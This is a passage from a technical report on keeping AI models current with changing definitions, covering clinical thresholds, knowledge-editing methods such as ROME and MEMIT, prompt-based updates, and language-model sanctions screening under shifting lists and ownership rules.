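Hospitals need to choose thresholds locally even when the definition stays the same. To catch 60 percent of Sepsis-3 cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold for the second version of Epic's sepsis model at 14 out of 100 in one health system and at 37 in another.

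### Criteria in code

A developer can also train a model to predict the underlying measurements and leave the definition to ordinary code. For hypertension, the model estimates the patient's blood pressure, and a separate line of code compares the estimate with the threshold. When a committee changes the threshold, the developer changes that line without retraining the model. The code can also store several versions of the definition with the dates each was in force, so one model could serve both Boston and Berlin, or reproduce the diagnosis a patient would have received in 2016.

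This works only if the model outputs its uncertainty along with its estimate. Suppose it estimates a patient's upper blood pressure number at 128, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Code that compares only the 128 with the threshold would return "no" under both US definitions. Code that uses the whole distribution would give a 12 percent chance of reaching 140 and a 42 percent chance of reaching 130, and the second figure might well be high enough for a doctor to want to measure the patient's blood pressure.

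The method works well when a revision moves a threshold on a measurement the model already predicts. It is less useful for the McDonald criteria, because new code can count the optic nerve as a fifth region only if the system has information about it. It is also awkward for sepsis, because the code would need forecasts of how several organs will function and, if it follows the usual query, of whether a doctor will order cultures and antibiotics. A model that predicts those orders would again be learning when clinicians recognise sepsis, which was the problem with Epic's first labels.

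## Rewriting a definition in the weights or in the prompt

When a hospital keeps the hypertension threshold in ordinary code, a developer can update it by changing one line, but a language model's weights contain no such line. A developer can give the model a new definition by changing the weights, through knowledge editing or further training, or by stating the definition in the prompt. Most research on editing concerns simple facts, such as which city a building is in, and these also make the methods easiest to explain.

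### Finding where a model stores a fact

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part passes information between words, and a feed-forward part transforms each word's vector separately. To find out which parts supply facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a technique called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

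1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every intermediate vector.
2. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction.
3. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one of the recorded vectors. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information about the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, feed-forward parts in the middle layers supply what it has learned about that subject.

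### A rank-one change

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix in one feed-forward part as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector that represents the subject. Multiplying it by the matrix gives a value, which is a vector that carries the subject's properties. To store a new fact, ROME changes the matrix as follows:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

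- W is the existing matrix.
- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random contexts so that it doesn't depend much on the words before the subject.
- v\* is the new value. The method searches for a vector that makes the model output the new fact, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a".
- C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text.
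- Λ is the gap between the new value and what the matrix returns now, scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly v\*.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change.

Real keys have thousands of entries, but suppose that keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and C has no effect. Let W be (4, 2) and the key for "hemp" (1, 0), so the matrix returns 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4. To make it return 10, ROME adds 6 to the first entry of W, giving (10, 2). A word with the key (0, 1) returns 2 before and after the edit. But if the key for "cannabis" is (0.8, 0.6), its value also rises, from 4.4 to 9.2. C⁻¹ reduces such side effects for the kinds of keys common in the Wikipedia sample.

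### MEMIT and plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning trains the model on the new statement and adjusts the weights step by step until the model outputs the desired words. It doesn't compute a key or a value first. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, the model answered the original question correctly 99.6 percent of the time and a rephrased version 82.1 percent of the time. When they also limited how far the weights could move, the figures fell to 92.3 and 47.2 percent.

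MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main mathematical difference. ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise among all the old and new values, measured by squared error. The change to a layer is

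Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the gap between the desired and current value for each. C₀ represents the existing keys, and giving it more weight protects old knowledge but makes the new facts fit less closely. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, using six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It makes a sixth of the change in the first layer, a fifth of what remains in the next, and so on, so each layer gets a roughly equal share.

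The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 10,000 successive ROME edits that taught GPT-J true facts.

| Method | Edited facts | Edited facts, rephrased | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

MEMIT added nearly all of the facts with almost no loss elsewhere, while ROME's successive edits erased most of the model's existing knowledge. But the answers in this test are typically a name or a few words, whereas an official definition is longer and affects many cases.

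### Swapping the definitions of 452 concepts

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConceptEdit, the first benchmark for editing definitions. It covers 452 everyday categories, such as "publisher" and "military person", with 8,767 example members. For each edit, the researchers replaced one category's definition with another's, tested the model, and restored its original weights before the next edit.

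In one edit, "military person" took on the definition of a jockey, someone who rides horses in races. The measures work as follows:

| Measure | Question for the edited model | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The definition of military person is" | Someone who rides horses in races |
| Generalization | The same question in other words | Someone who rides horses in races |
| Locality | "The definition of bacteria is" | The same as before the edit |
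| Instance change | Does Earle Wheeler, an American general, belong to the category "military person"? | No |

The results for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 were, in percent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 0.7 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 32.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 | 30.8 |
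| New definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 3.8 |

These figures are for swaps between related categories. With unrelated categories, they differed by at most 5 points.

After fine-tuning, the model could give the new definition perfectly, but it changed its classification for only 3 of the 452 categories. With ROME, it changed 148. Which method changes more classifications depends on the model. In GPT-J, fine-tuning changed about 19 percent and ROME 14 percent. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning changed none and ROME 11 percent.

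The reliability scores overstate how reliably a model would reproduce a definition in use. The test gives the model the correct preceding text before checking each token (a word or part of a word), so one mistake can't affect the rest. In use, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. The definitions average 13 tokens. If a model gets each token right 92 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, it will produce a 13-token definition without error only about a third of the time (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34).

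Wang and colleagues therefore also let the models write freely and had GPT-4 compare the results with both definitions. Even for fine-tuning, which had a perfect reliability score, only 366 of the 452 texts were closer to the new definition, while 71 were closer to the old one. Some texts mixed the two. After an edit redefined "beach volleyball player" as a candidate for an award or position, one model described a person with the potential to play beach volleyball competitively.

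### Definitions that have to classify cases

The difference between reciting a definition and applying it matters more for a statute than for an encyclopedia, because a statute defines a term to decide which cases a rule covers. A developer might edit a model on December 11, 2026, the day most of the new hemp definition is due to take effect. If the model then recites the limit of 0.4 milligrams per container but still classifies a gummy with 5 milligrams of THC as hemp, the edit has failed, because a seller needs to know whether the product counts as hemp.

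ConceptEdit is an imperfect guide to how often this would happen. It replaces the whole definition, so every old member of the category should drop out, and a model that answered "no" to every question would get a perfect score for instance change. A real amendment usually reclassifies only some cases. The new hemp definition excludes the gummy but still covers a rope made of hemp fibre, and a useful test of an edited statute would need cases of both kinds. Wang and colleagues also left out abstract concepts such as rules, which are closer to what statutes define.

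An edit with ROME might change a model's definition of a category but not its classifications, possibly because ROME changes a feed-forward matrix while the model may classify partly through attention. In causal tracing on Llama-2, attention in the first ten or so layers mattered most when a question linked a category to one of its members. This evidence comes from "publisher" and a few other categories, which is too few to show whether the explanation is correct.

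### Many edits to one model

ConceptEdit's scores come from models with a single edit, but legislatures keep amending definitions. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used ROME to change one definition after another in the same copy of Llama-2, and tested the model only after the last edit, on all the edited definitions and on general tasks. The figures are percentages.

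| Definitions edited | New definitions reproduced | Unrelated definitions unchanged | Math problems solved | Inference questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 36 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 55 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| 100 | 28 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The inference questions have two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of zero suggests the model no longer produced usable answers. Edits of simple facts did less damage. General abilities stayed fairly stable up to about 50 edits and declined noticeably after 100.

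Ma and colleagues link the damage to the matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix can stretch a vector. When this ratio is high, a small disturbance can have large effects. The ratio rose with the number of edits, so the 201st edit could do more harm than the first. Their remedy, PRUNE, reduces how far the accumulated changes stretch vectors in the directions where they stretch them most. With PRUNE, the model still solved 73 percent of the math problems after 200 edits, but it reproduced only 36 percent of the new definitions, so PRUNE protects general abilities better than it protects the edits.

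MEMIT lasts longer but has the same problem. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J caused a long, gradual loss of other facts, followed by a collapse. MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts therefore depends on making all the changes together. A developer could collect amendments and apply them in one batch, starting from the original weights each time. This would avoid editing weights that had already been edited, but all the tests would have to be repeated for each batch.

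Keeping official definitions current can require many edits to a model. Thailand's decrees and ministerial regulations alone number about six a week. If each required only one edit, the model would need 100 edits in about four months.

These experiments used models that are now far behind the best, and newer editing methods exist. One, AlphaEdit, is related to MEMIT and designed to confine changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. It still performed poorly in a 2026 test on cancer guidelines.

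### Training on contrasts between old and new advice

Huang and colleagues, who trained a small model on cancer guidelines, ran that test (a different group ran the Civil Code test). They asked whether the form of the training material affects how well a model learns a revision. They used Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

The researchers first showed the model current recommendations from US cancer guidelines and asked whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and recorded the contrast. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned these contrasts into patient cases. The "old" recommendation in each contrast is therefore the model's own incorrect answer, which may not match an earlier guideline.

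The cases came as short-answer, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and extended-matching questions. In extended matching, several related cases share one list of possible answers, so the model has to match each patient to the right recommendation. Each format had 2,530 training items, and clinical experts reviewed samples of them.

The main test, SEER-Bench, has 1,992 cases based on records from a US cancer registry. Each case leaves out one part of the cancer's stage, such as how far it has spread to the lymph nodes, and the model has to infer it. A second test, HealthBench Professional, checks whether the model can still answer clinicians' questions in general.

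| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Trained on extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Trained on short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |
| Updated with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Given three retrieved passages | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |

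AlphaEdit barely improved the staging answers and removed most of the model's general medical ability. With RECIPE, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a learned prompt to matching questions, the model got more stages right, but often without sound reasoning. Even the retrieved passages did some harm, so adding text to a small model's prompt is not automatically safe.

The gain from extended matching seems to depend on grouping related cases. When Huang and colleagues mixed unrelated cases in the same format, accuracy fell to 62.5 percent, and to 56.1 percent with correct reasoning. Giving the other formats about 2.7 times as much training text didn't close the gap. This makes sense for definitions, because a model has to learn from an amendment where the line between neighbouring cases now runs.

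But the study gives little direct evidence that the training replaced outdated rules. An earlier staging rule would have led to a different stage in only 2.5 percent of the test cases, about 50. Accuracy on these rose from 56 to 62 percent, about three more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Most of the overall gain came from cases where the earlier rules give the same stage, so the model may simply have become better at staging cancer.

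Cancer stages are official definitions that affect how patients are treated. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side. Until the end of 2024, this was stage IIIA, for which drug treatment followed by surgery was an option. Since January 1, 2025, the rules have distinguished between spread to one group of nodes and spread to several, so the same patient is now at stage IIIB, and the usual treatment is chemotherapy with radiation. A model that uses the old definition could point the patient towards an operation that may not help.

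The bladder cancer example shows how persuasive an outdated answer can be. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended that doctors consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced disease who had already had chemotherapy and immunotherapy. It noted that tumours had responded in 27 percent of patients and that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted accelerated approval. The approval for this cancer was later withdrawn, and the 2025 guideline dropped the recommendation. The response rate from the earlier trial is still correct, so a model can cite accurate evidence for advice that no longer applies.

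This case is an illustration, not one of the test questions, but it shows a problem with knowledge editing. Changing "recommended" to "not recommended" leaves the response rate and the approval in the weights, where they can still support the old advice. Deleting them would also be wrong, because doctors may need the drug's history. The model has to learn how the withdrawal changes the importance of the older evidence, which is difficult to teach well with a single new key and value.

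### A new definition in the prompt

Developers can put a new definition in the prompt without changing the model's weights. ConceptEdit tested this with a one-line prompt containing the term and its new definition. Llama-2 reproduced the definition about as well as after a ROME edit to its weights, and it handled rephrased questions better. But it changed its classification for only 17 of the 452 categories.

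This was a difficult test for the method because the line didn't tell the model to use the new definition when classifying. A legal assistant's prompt would normally tell the model to apply the statute it contains. Before the question, the model also saw two solved examples that used ordinary categories, including one that placed a real publisher in the category "publisher". These could easily have led the model to revert to the ordinary meaning.

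Older models sometimes ignored the prompt even when it didn't contradict anything they had learned. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and asked for the person's occupation. GPT-J ranked the correct occupation first among 28 only 55 percent of the time. For example, when a sentence described someone who trained golfers, GPT-J identified that person as a professional golfer.

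Strong prior associations caused similar failures. Given a prompt stating that Leonhard Euler's field was opera, GPT-J still described a mathematician. But when the prompt placed the Netherlands in Antarctica, its output matched the prompt. The same paper includes a test that redefines words. To address failures like the Euler example, Hernandez and colleagues developed REMEDI, which computes a vector from the new information and adds it to the model's internal vector for the person or thing described. This leaves both the weights and the prompt unchanged. REMEDI raised accuracy on the occupation test from 55 to 71 percent, and they report that it often worked where prompting failed.

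Current models follow the prompt far more reliably, though not perfectly. When the prompt included the right version of a French tax article, eleven recent models gave the correct number 99 percent of the time. Given a revised medical guideline, GPT-5.6 Sol fully incorporated 78 percent of the changes. In LawShift, the closest match to ConceptEdit's instance change, Han and colleagues gave models an altered criminal provision. Those models, from 2025, still had trouble when the alteration should have changed the outcome of a case. Models with the strongest tendency to use an old meaning may need a prompt that states the rule, says that it replaces the old one and asks the model to apply the new rule step by step, but none of these studies tested such a prompt on redefined terms.

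### Cost, reversal and audit

Changing a definition in the weights avoids making prompts longer. If a company includes a 300-token definition with a million questions, the model processes 300 million extra tokens, compared with 1.66 million tokens in the best training set in the cancer study. Changing the weights could therefore take less compute for a term that comes up in almost every question. But retrieval can reduce the extra tokens by adding the definition only to questions that need it, and the comparison leaves out the work of testing an edited model. Weight editing also requires access to the weights, which customers of closed models don't have.

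A developer can undo a prompt by deleting or replacing the text. A single ROME edit is almost as easy to undo, because the developer can save the added matrix and subtract it later. But when a developer makes many edits in sequence, each is calculated from the weights that the previous edits left behind, as Ma and colleagues explain. If the developer removes the fourth of ten edits, the six later ones no longer fit the matrix exactly. The cancer study used LoRA, which puts the changes from training in separate add-on matrices. A developer can remove the whole update by unloading these matrices, but can't remove one recommendation at a time.

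If a company logs its prompts, an auditor can read which definition the model received on a given day. An auditor can't read a definition from the weights this way, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help identify which layers were edited, and that the edited matrix can reveal what kind of relation changed. This could help an auditor when a company has kept poor records. With either method, checking whether the model applies the new definition correctly still requires test cases.

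### Keeping the old version

The main weakness of editing a model's weights to update a legal definition is that courts still need the old one. Someone charged over hemp sold in October 2026 needs the definition that governed the sale, and an edit that overwrites it would build recency bias into the model.

ROME and MEMIT make it hard to keep both versions of a definition. MEMIT doesn't accept two different answers for the same subject and relation in one batch. A developer could try adding a date to the question, but the key comes from the end of the subject's name, and the method averages it over random contexts so that the words before the name matter little. The key for "hemp" would be much the same in a question about 2025 as in one about 2027, so the edit would probably affect both answers. A developer might be able to store one long value that contains both definitions and their dates,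 but none of these experiments tried that, and the mixed-up texts in ConceptEdit suggest it would be difficult.

A developer could instead save a separate set of edits for each period and load the one that matches the date of the facts. This would work when one version covers the whole case. But in a Chinese dispute over a 2019 contract, the old law can govern a payment due in 2020 while the Civil Code governs one due in 2022. No single set of edits would fit that case, whereas a prompt can include both provisions with the dates each applied.

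## Sanctions lists

A sanctions authority can change who counts as a sanctioned person on any working day, and banks have to act on the change almost at once. Developers usually have more time to retrain or edit a model after a legislature amends a definition, which may not happen for decades.

### A definition made of names

The term "sanctioned person" mostly means someone whom an authority has put on a list. It has no test like the one for hypertension, which anyone can apply to a blood pressure reading. If two business partners have done exactly the same things and the authority has listed only one, only that one is sanctioned.

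The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the best-known list, the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN List). US banks must freeze the property of anyone on it and generally may not deal with them without OFAC's permission.

Other authorities keep their own lists. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) counted 3,330 people on the UK list and 3,773 on the EU list on November 4, 2026, leaving out those without a date of birth or a name in Latin script. Matching the two lists left 5,296 different people, about two thirds of whom were on only one list. Whether someone counts as sanctioned therefore depends on which authority's list is used, as well as on the date.

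OFAC updates its sanctions lists daily, across more than 30 programs, according to the law firm Bracewell (2022). The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, calls on countries to apply targeted financial sanctions "without delay", and Turkish law uses the same words.

A bank can't rely on a model's training data to screen customers against a sanctions list. If the training text ends six months before the model's release and the bank then uses the model for a year, the model's information about the list is 12 months old on average. Even at the cutoff, the model could probably reproduce the famous entries but few of the thousands of others. The bank also needs the complete list to confirm that a customer is not on it.

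### Two weeks at MidFirst Bank

A bank has little time to act when a customer is added to a sanctions list. On September 21, 2020, at 12:36 p.m., OFAC added two customers of MidFirst Bank to the SDN List. Between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon, the bank processed five transactions for them worth $604,000, including $400,000 that one customer moved between accounts at the bank. Over the next two weeks, it processed 29 more, worth $9,879, according to OFAC's enforcement notice (2022).

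The bank had hired a vendor to screen its customers against the list. The vendor's daily check covered only new customers and those whose details, such as a name or address, had changed. The vendor and the bank's own process each checked everyone else once a month, but the bank believed that the vendor checked all customers daily. The vendor reported the two matches on October 5, and the bank then blocked the accounts.

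OFAC issued MidFirst a formal finding of violation but no fine, partly because the delay was short and the largest transfers were internal. OFAC lets each bank decide how often to rescreen its customers, based on the bank's assessment of its own risk. MidFirst now rescreens all its customers whenever the SDN List changes.

The screening software was conventional, with no language model involved. The list was up to date, but nobody had compared it with the existing customers. A bank that gave a language model the newest list could make the same mistake by running the model only once a month.

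A nightly check would not have helped much either. It would have stopped the 29 later transactions, but 98 percent of the money moved within six hours of the listing.

### Companies that are not on the list

An authority can also change who is sanctioned without editing a list entry. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, even if the company is not on the list.

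OFAC changed this rule on August 13, 2014. According to White & Case, it had until then informally advised that the holdings of several blocked persons should not be added together. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) reversed that advice. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* repeats OFAC's example of a company in which two blocked persons each own 25 percent. Neither stake is enough alone, but together they reach the 50 percent threshold, so the company became blocked on August 13 even though no entry on the list had changed.

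Indirect ownership makes the calculation harder. Suppose A and B are blocked persons who own 35 and 15 percent of company C, and C owns 50 percent of company D. C is blocked under the rule because A and B together own half of it, and D is blocked because C owns half of it. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives A and B only 25 percent of D, which would lead to the wrong conclusion that D is not blocked. A program can avoid this error by starting with the listed persons, adding every company in which blocked persons together hold at least half, and repeating until it finds no more.

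The program needs ownership records, which may be incomplete or out of date even when the list and the rule are current. OFAC also advises caution with companies that blocked persons control by other means or in which they hold a large minority stake, since it may list these companies later.

### The end of the Syria program

Until mid-2025, the United States had comprehensive sanctions on Syria, which banned most dealings with the country and blocked its government's property. On June 30, 2025, the president signed an order ending them the next day. Kelley Drye's *White House Terminates Most Syria Sanctions* reports that OFAC removed 518 people and entities from the SDN List and designated 139 with ties to the former government.

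Other parts of the program ended later, according to the official timelines from OFAC and OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026):

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | The six presidential orders behind the program lose effect |
| July 8, 2025 | The State Department revokes the foreign terrorist designation of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad |
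| August 25, 2025 | OFAC removes the Syrian Sanctions Regulations from the Code of Federal Regulations |
| December 18, 2025 | Congress's repeal of the Caesar Act, a separate sanctions law, takes effect |
| August 24, 2026 | Syria is no longer a designated state sponsor of terrorism, and HTS comes off the SDN List |

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the official code still contained regulations that no longer had a legal basis. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) stayed on the SDN List for more than a year after losing its other terrorist designation.

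The United States no longer has comprehensive sanctions on Syria, but its sanctions list still includes Assad and his associates, human rights abusers, traffickers in the drug captagon, and several other groups. Payments made before July 1, 2025 remain subject to the old Syrian regulations, because OFAC can still pursue violations from that period. An auditor therefore needs to filter both the list and the regulations by date.

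A model that relies on memory might approve a payment to one of the 139 parties still under sanctions if it has learned only that the US lifted its sanctions on Syria. If its training text ends before that change, it might block a payment to one of the 518 parties no longer under sanctions.

A current list doesn't fully prevent the second error. Kurdistan24's *Details of Individuals and Entities Removed from U.S. Sanctions* includes the company Apex Development and Projects among those removed. Suppose it now applies for a bank account and a model reviews the application. A search of the current list finds nothing to add to the prompt, but the model may rely on the old listing from its training data and recommend refusing the company. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, models nearly always followed an up-to-date document in the prompt, but here the prompt contains no document about the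 company's status. The bank could supply one by keeping removed entries with their dates, so that the prompt includes a line such as "listed until June 30, 2025".

### The rule on affiliates

The US Commerce Department has a separate list for exports, the Entity List. Exporters need a license to send certain goods to the companies on it, and the department often refuses to grant one. For years the restrictions covered a listed company's branch offices but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless the department listed those too.

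The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was concerned that listed companies were setting up new firms to get around the restrictions, so on September 29, 2025 it adopted the Affiliates Rule, a 50 percent rule modelled on OFAC's. BIS acknowledged in its Federal Register notice (2025) that the government's combined screening list would no longer name every foreign company under Entity List restrictions. Exporters had to work out the ownership themselves, and BIS could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. If they could not determine how much of a foreign company a listed company owned, they had to resolve the question, find an exception or apply for a license.

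Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) included instructions for restoring the rule on November 10, 2026, "absent a future extension". BIS filed an extension on November 5, 2026 and published it on November 9, the last day of the suspension. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the rule is now suspended through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so whether the rule returns in January may depend on diplomacy.

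BIS's own example uses the same 35 and 15 percent stakes as above, with A and B on the Entity List and company C unlisted. C's status has changed as follows:

| Date of export | Do Entity List restrictions apply to C? |
|---|---|
| Before September 29, 2025 | No |
| September 29 to November 9, 2025 | Yes, though a temporary license allowed some transactions |
| November 10, 2025 to January 10, 2027 | No |
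| From January 11, 2027 | Yes, unless BIS acts again |

A model whose training text ends in October 2025 would probably classify C as restricted today. A model with text up to the summer of 2026 might do the same, because the rule was then due to return on November 10. Both would be wrong in December 2026. Their answers could also conflate this rule with OFAC's 50 percent rule, which has applied throughout and would block C today if A and B were on the SDN List.

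Ordinary code could fail here as well. A compliance program that loaded the 2025 notice and automatically activated the rule on November 10, 2026, would have begun blocking lawful exports unless someone had added the extension the day before. Extracting dates from official text is also risky, as the extension notice gives the original rule's publication date as September 30, 2025 in one place and September 20 in another.

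### Clearing alerts under a written policy

A bank with the right list and ownership rule still has to decide whether a customer is the person on the list. Software searches for similar names, and most of its alerts concern innocent people. An analyst clears each alert or sends it to an investigator. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether open models that a bank can run itself could do the analyst's job.

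Huyut created 12,200 synthetic customers. 1,200 were people from the UK or EU list whose names had been varied, for example with typing errors, a changed word order or a Turkish spelling (Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman). Half of these 1,200 also had a slightly different date of birth. The other 11,000 customers were innocent. They included people who shared a listed person's name but were at least five years older or younger, and people who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a similar-looking family name.

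Each model received a 291-word policy, the customer's details and the full list entry. The policy allowed it to clear an alert only if clear evidence showed that the customer was someone else, either because the date of birth conflicted with every date on the entry or because the name was really a different name. Small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts. The comparison was a simple rule that cleared alerts only for conflicting dates.

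The table shows the results for alerts from ordinary name matching. "Corrected" leaves out customers affected by a data error.

| Method | Listed people missed | Listed people missed, corrected | Innocent customers sent to investigators, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0% | 0% | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
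| Gemma-4-31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

All three models reduced the investigators' workload, and Gemma nearly eliminated it. Unlike the date rule, the models could distinguish a listed person from someone else with a similar family name.

Huyut registered a safety test before the experiment. A model would pass if its miss rate was at most 2 percentage points above the date rule's, allowing for sampling error. All three models passed. But the date rule should not have missed anyone, because none of the listed people was supposed to have a conflicting date of birth.

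Huyut traced the misses to the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result was not a usable day, it set the day to 18. Someone born on the 31st could be given the 18th, which counts as a conflict under the policy. This affected 21 customers. The rule lost points for correctly clearing those who raised an alert. The models sent some of them to an investigator, which went against the policy but gained them points.

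Without these customers, the rule misses nobody and all three models fail the safety test. The upper bounds of the confidence intervals for the difference range from 2.5 to 3.2 points. Huyut made this correction after seeing the results, which normally weakens a finding, but the reason for it is easy to verify and doesn't depend on how any model performed.

The experiment tests how well models apply a policy, not the effect of an outdated list. Huyut drew the listed customers and the entries in the prompts from the same download. If that list had been a month old, the rule and the models would have received the same wrong entries, and anyone added to the official list since then would not have triggered an alert.

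The name search also missed more people than the models did, which missed between 17 and 24. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, mostly those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. It found only 69 percent of the names with these spellings, and adding a search that compares names as vectors raised this to 74 percent.

These results are for mid-sized models with reasoning switched off, and real customer data is messier. Larger models that reason first may well do better.

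### Screening rules that change during use

Banks also change their own instructions on what counts as a match. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, a system that learns such changes while it works. TikTok Pay, a payment service, uses ARIA to screen new customers against lists of sanctioned people and others who need extra checks, such as politicians.

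ARIA makes a preliminary decision and then answers questions about it, such as what it has assumed and whether the rule it used might be out of date. If its confidence is moderate or low, it queries a human expert. It stores the expert's answer with the date and compares it with similar stored rules.

In one example, a rule from April 10, 2025 requires an exact match for Chinese names in Latin letters. On May 5, an expert explains that small spelling differences, such as "Zang" for "Zhang", are acceptable if other details match closely. ARIA marks the old rule as superseded and links it to the new one. If the expert's answer is ambiguous, ARIA asks whether the old rule still applies in other cases.

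When a new case comes in, ARIA ranks the stored rules by

score = validity × exp(−λ × age) × relevance

Validity is 1 for a current rule, 0 for a superseded one and something in between for a doubtful one. Age is the time since an expert last confirmed the rule, and λ sets how fast the score falls with age. If λ halves the score every 100 days, a valid rule last confirmed 300 days ago scores one eighth as much as an equally relevant one confirmed today. This decay suits informal advice but not official rules, which apply in full until someone repeals them. Because superseded rules score zero, an auditor reviewing an April case also cannot use this ranking to find the April rule, even though the store still contains it.

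He and colleagues tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which only 156 were true matches. The results with GPT-4o, now an old model, were:

| System | True matches found | Non-matches cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without guidance | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Fixed store with equivalent expert guidance | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| ARIA, up to 1,000 questions to experts | 89.1% | 80.3% |
| ARIA, unlimited questions (3,121 asked) | 94.3% | 88.1% |

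With 1,000 questions, ARIA missed 17 of the 156 true matches and wrongly matched about 2,300 customers. A match normally prevents someone from opening an account, so these errors would be serious if nobody reviewed them.

The gain over the fixed store suggests that asking during use helps, but He and colleagues don't report how many rules changed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from those rules. An experiment with 100 questions gives a hint. Without the step that resolves conflicts between rules, ARIA found 80.1 percent of the matches instead of 83.3, a difference of five people. Without the ranking by date and validity, it found as many matches as the full version but cleared slightly fewer of the non-matches.

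ARIA learns of changes to official definitions only through an expert, and it won't ask one if it is highly confident in an outdated rule. The question about outdated rules should reduce this risk. A bank can avoid the problem by loading official changes when the authority publishes them.

### Dividing the work

The evidence favours using the list, the code and the model for different functions. The list should come directly from the authority, and each new version should trigger a check of every existing customer. Old versions should be labelled with the time of day as well as the date. On September 21, 2020, a payment by one of MidFirst's two customers was lawful at 10 a.m. and a violation at 2 p.m., so an auditor could not tell which list applied from a filter that used only dates.

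Code can compare dates of birth, add up ownership stakes and store each ownership rule with the dates it was in force. If ownership is unknown, the code should return "unknown" and leave the case to a person, because treating a missing record as zero ownership would clear the company.

The model is most useful for judging whether two names are spellings of the same name. Huyut proposes this division but did not test it. The reasons for the models' misses, after the correction, give a rough idea of what it might achieve:

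| Model | Listed people missed | Called the dates conflicting | Called the names different | Cleared the alert against its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
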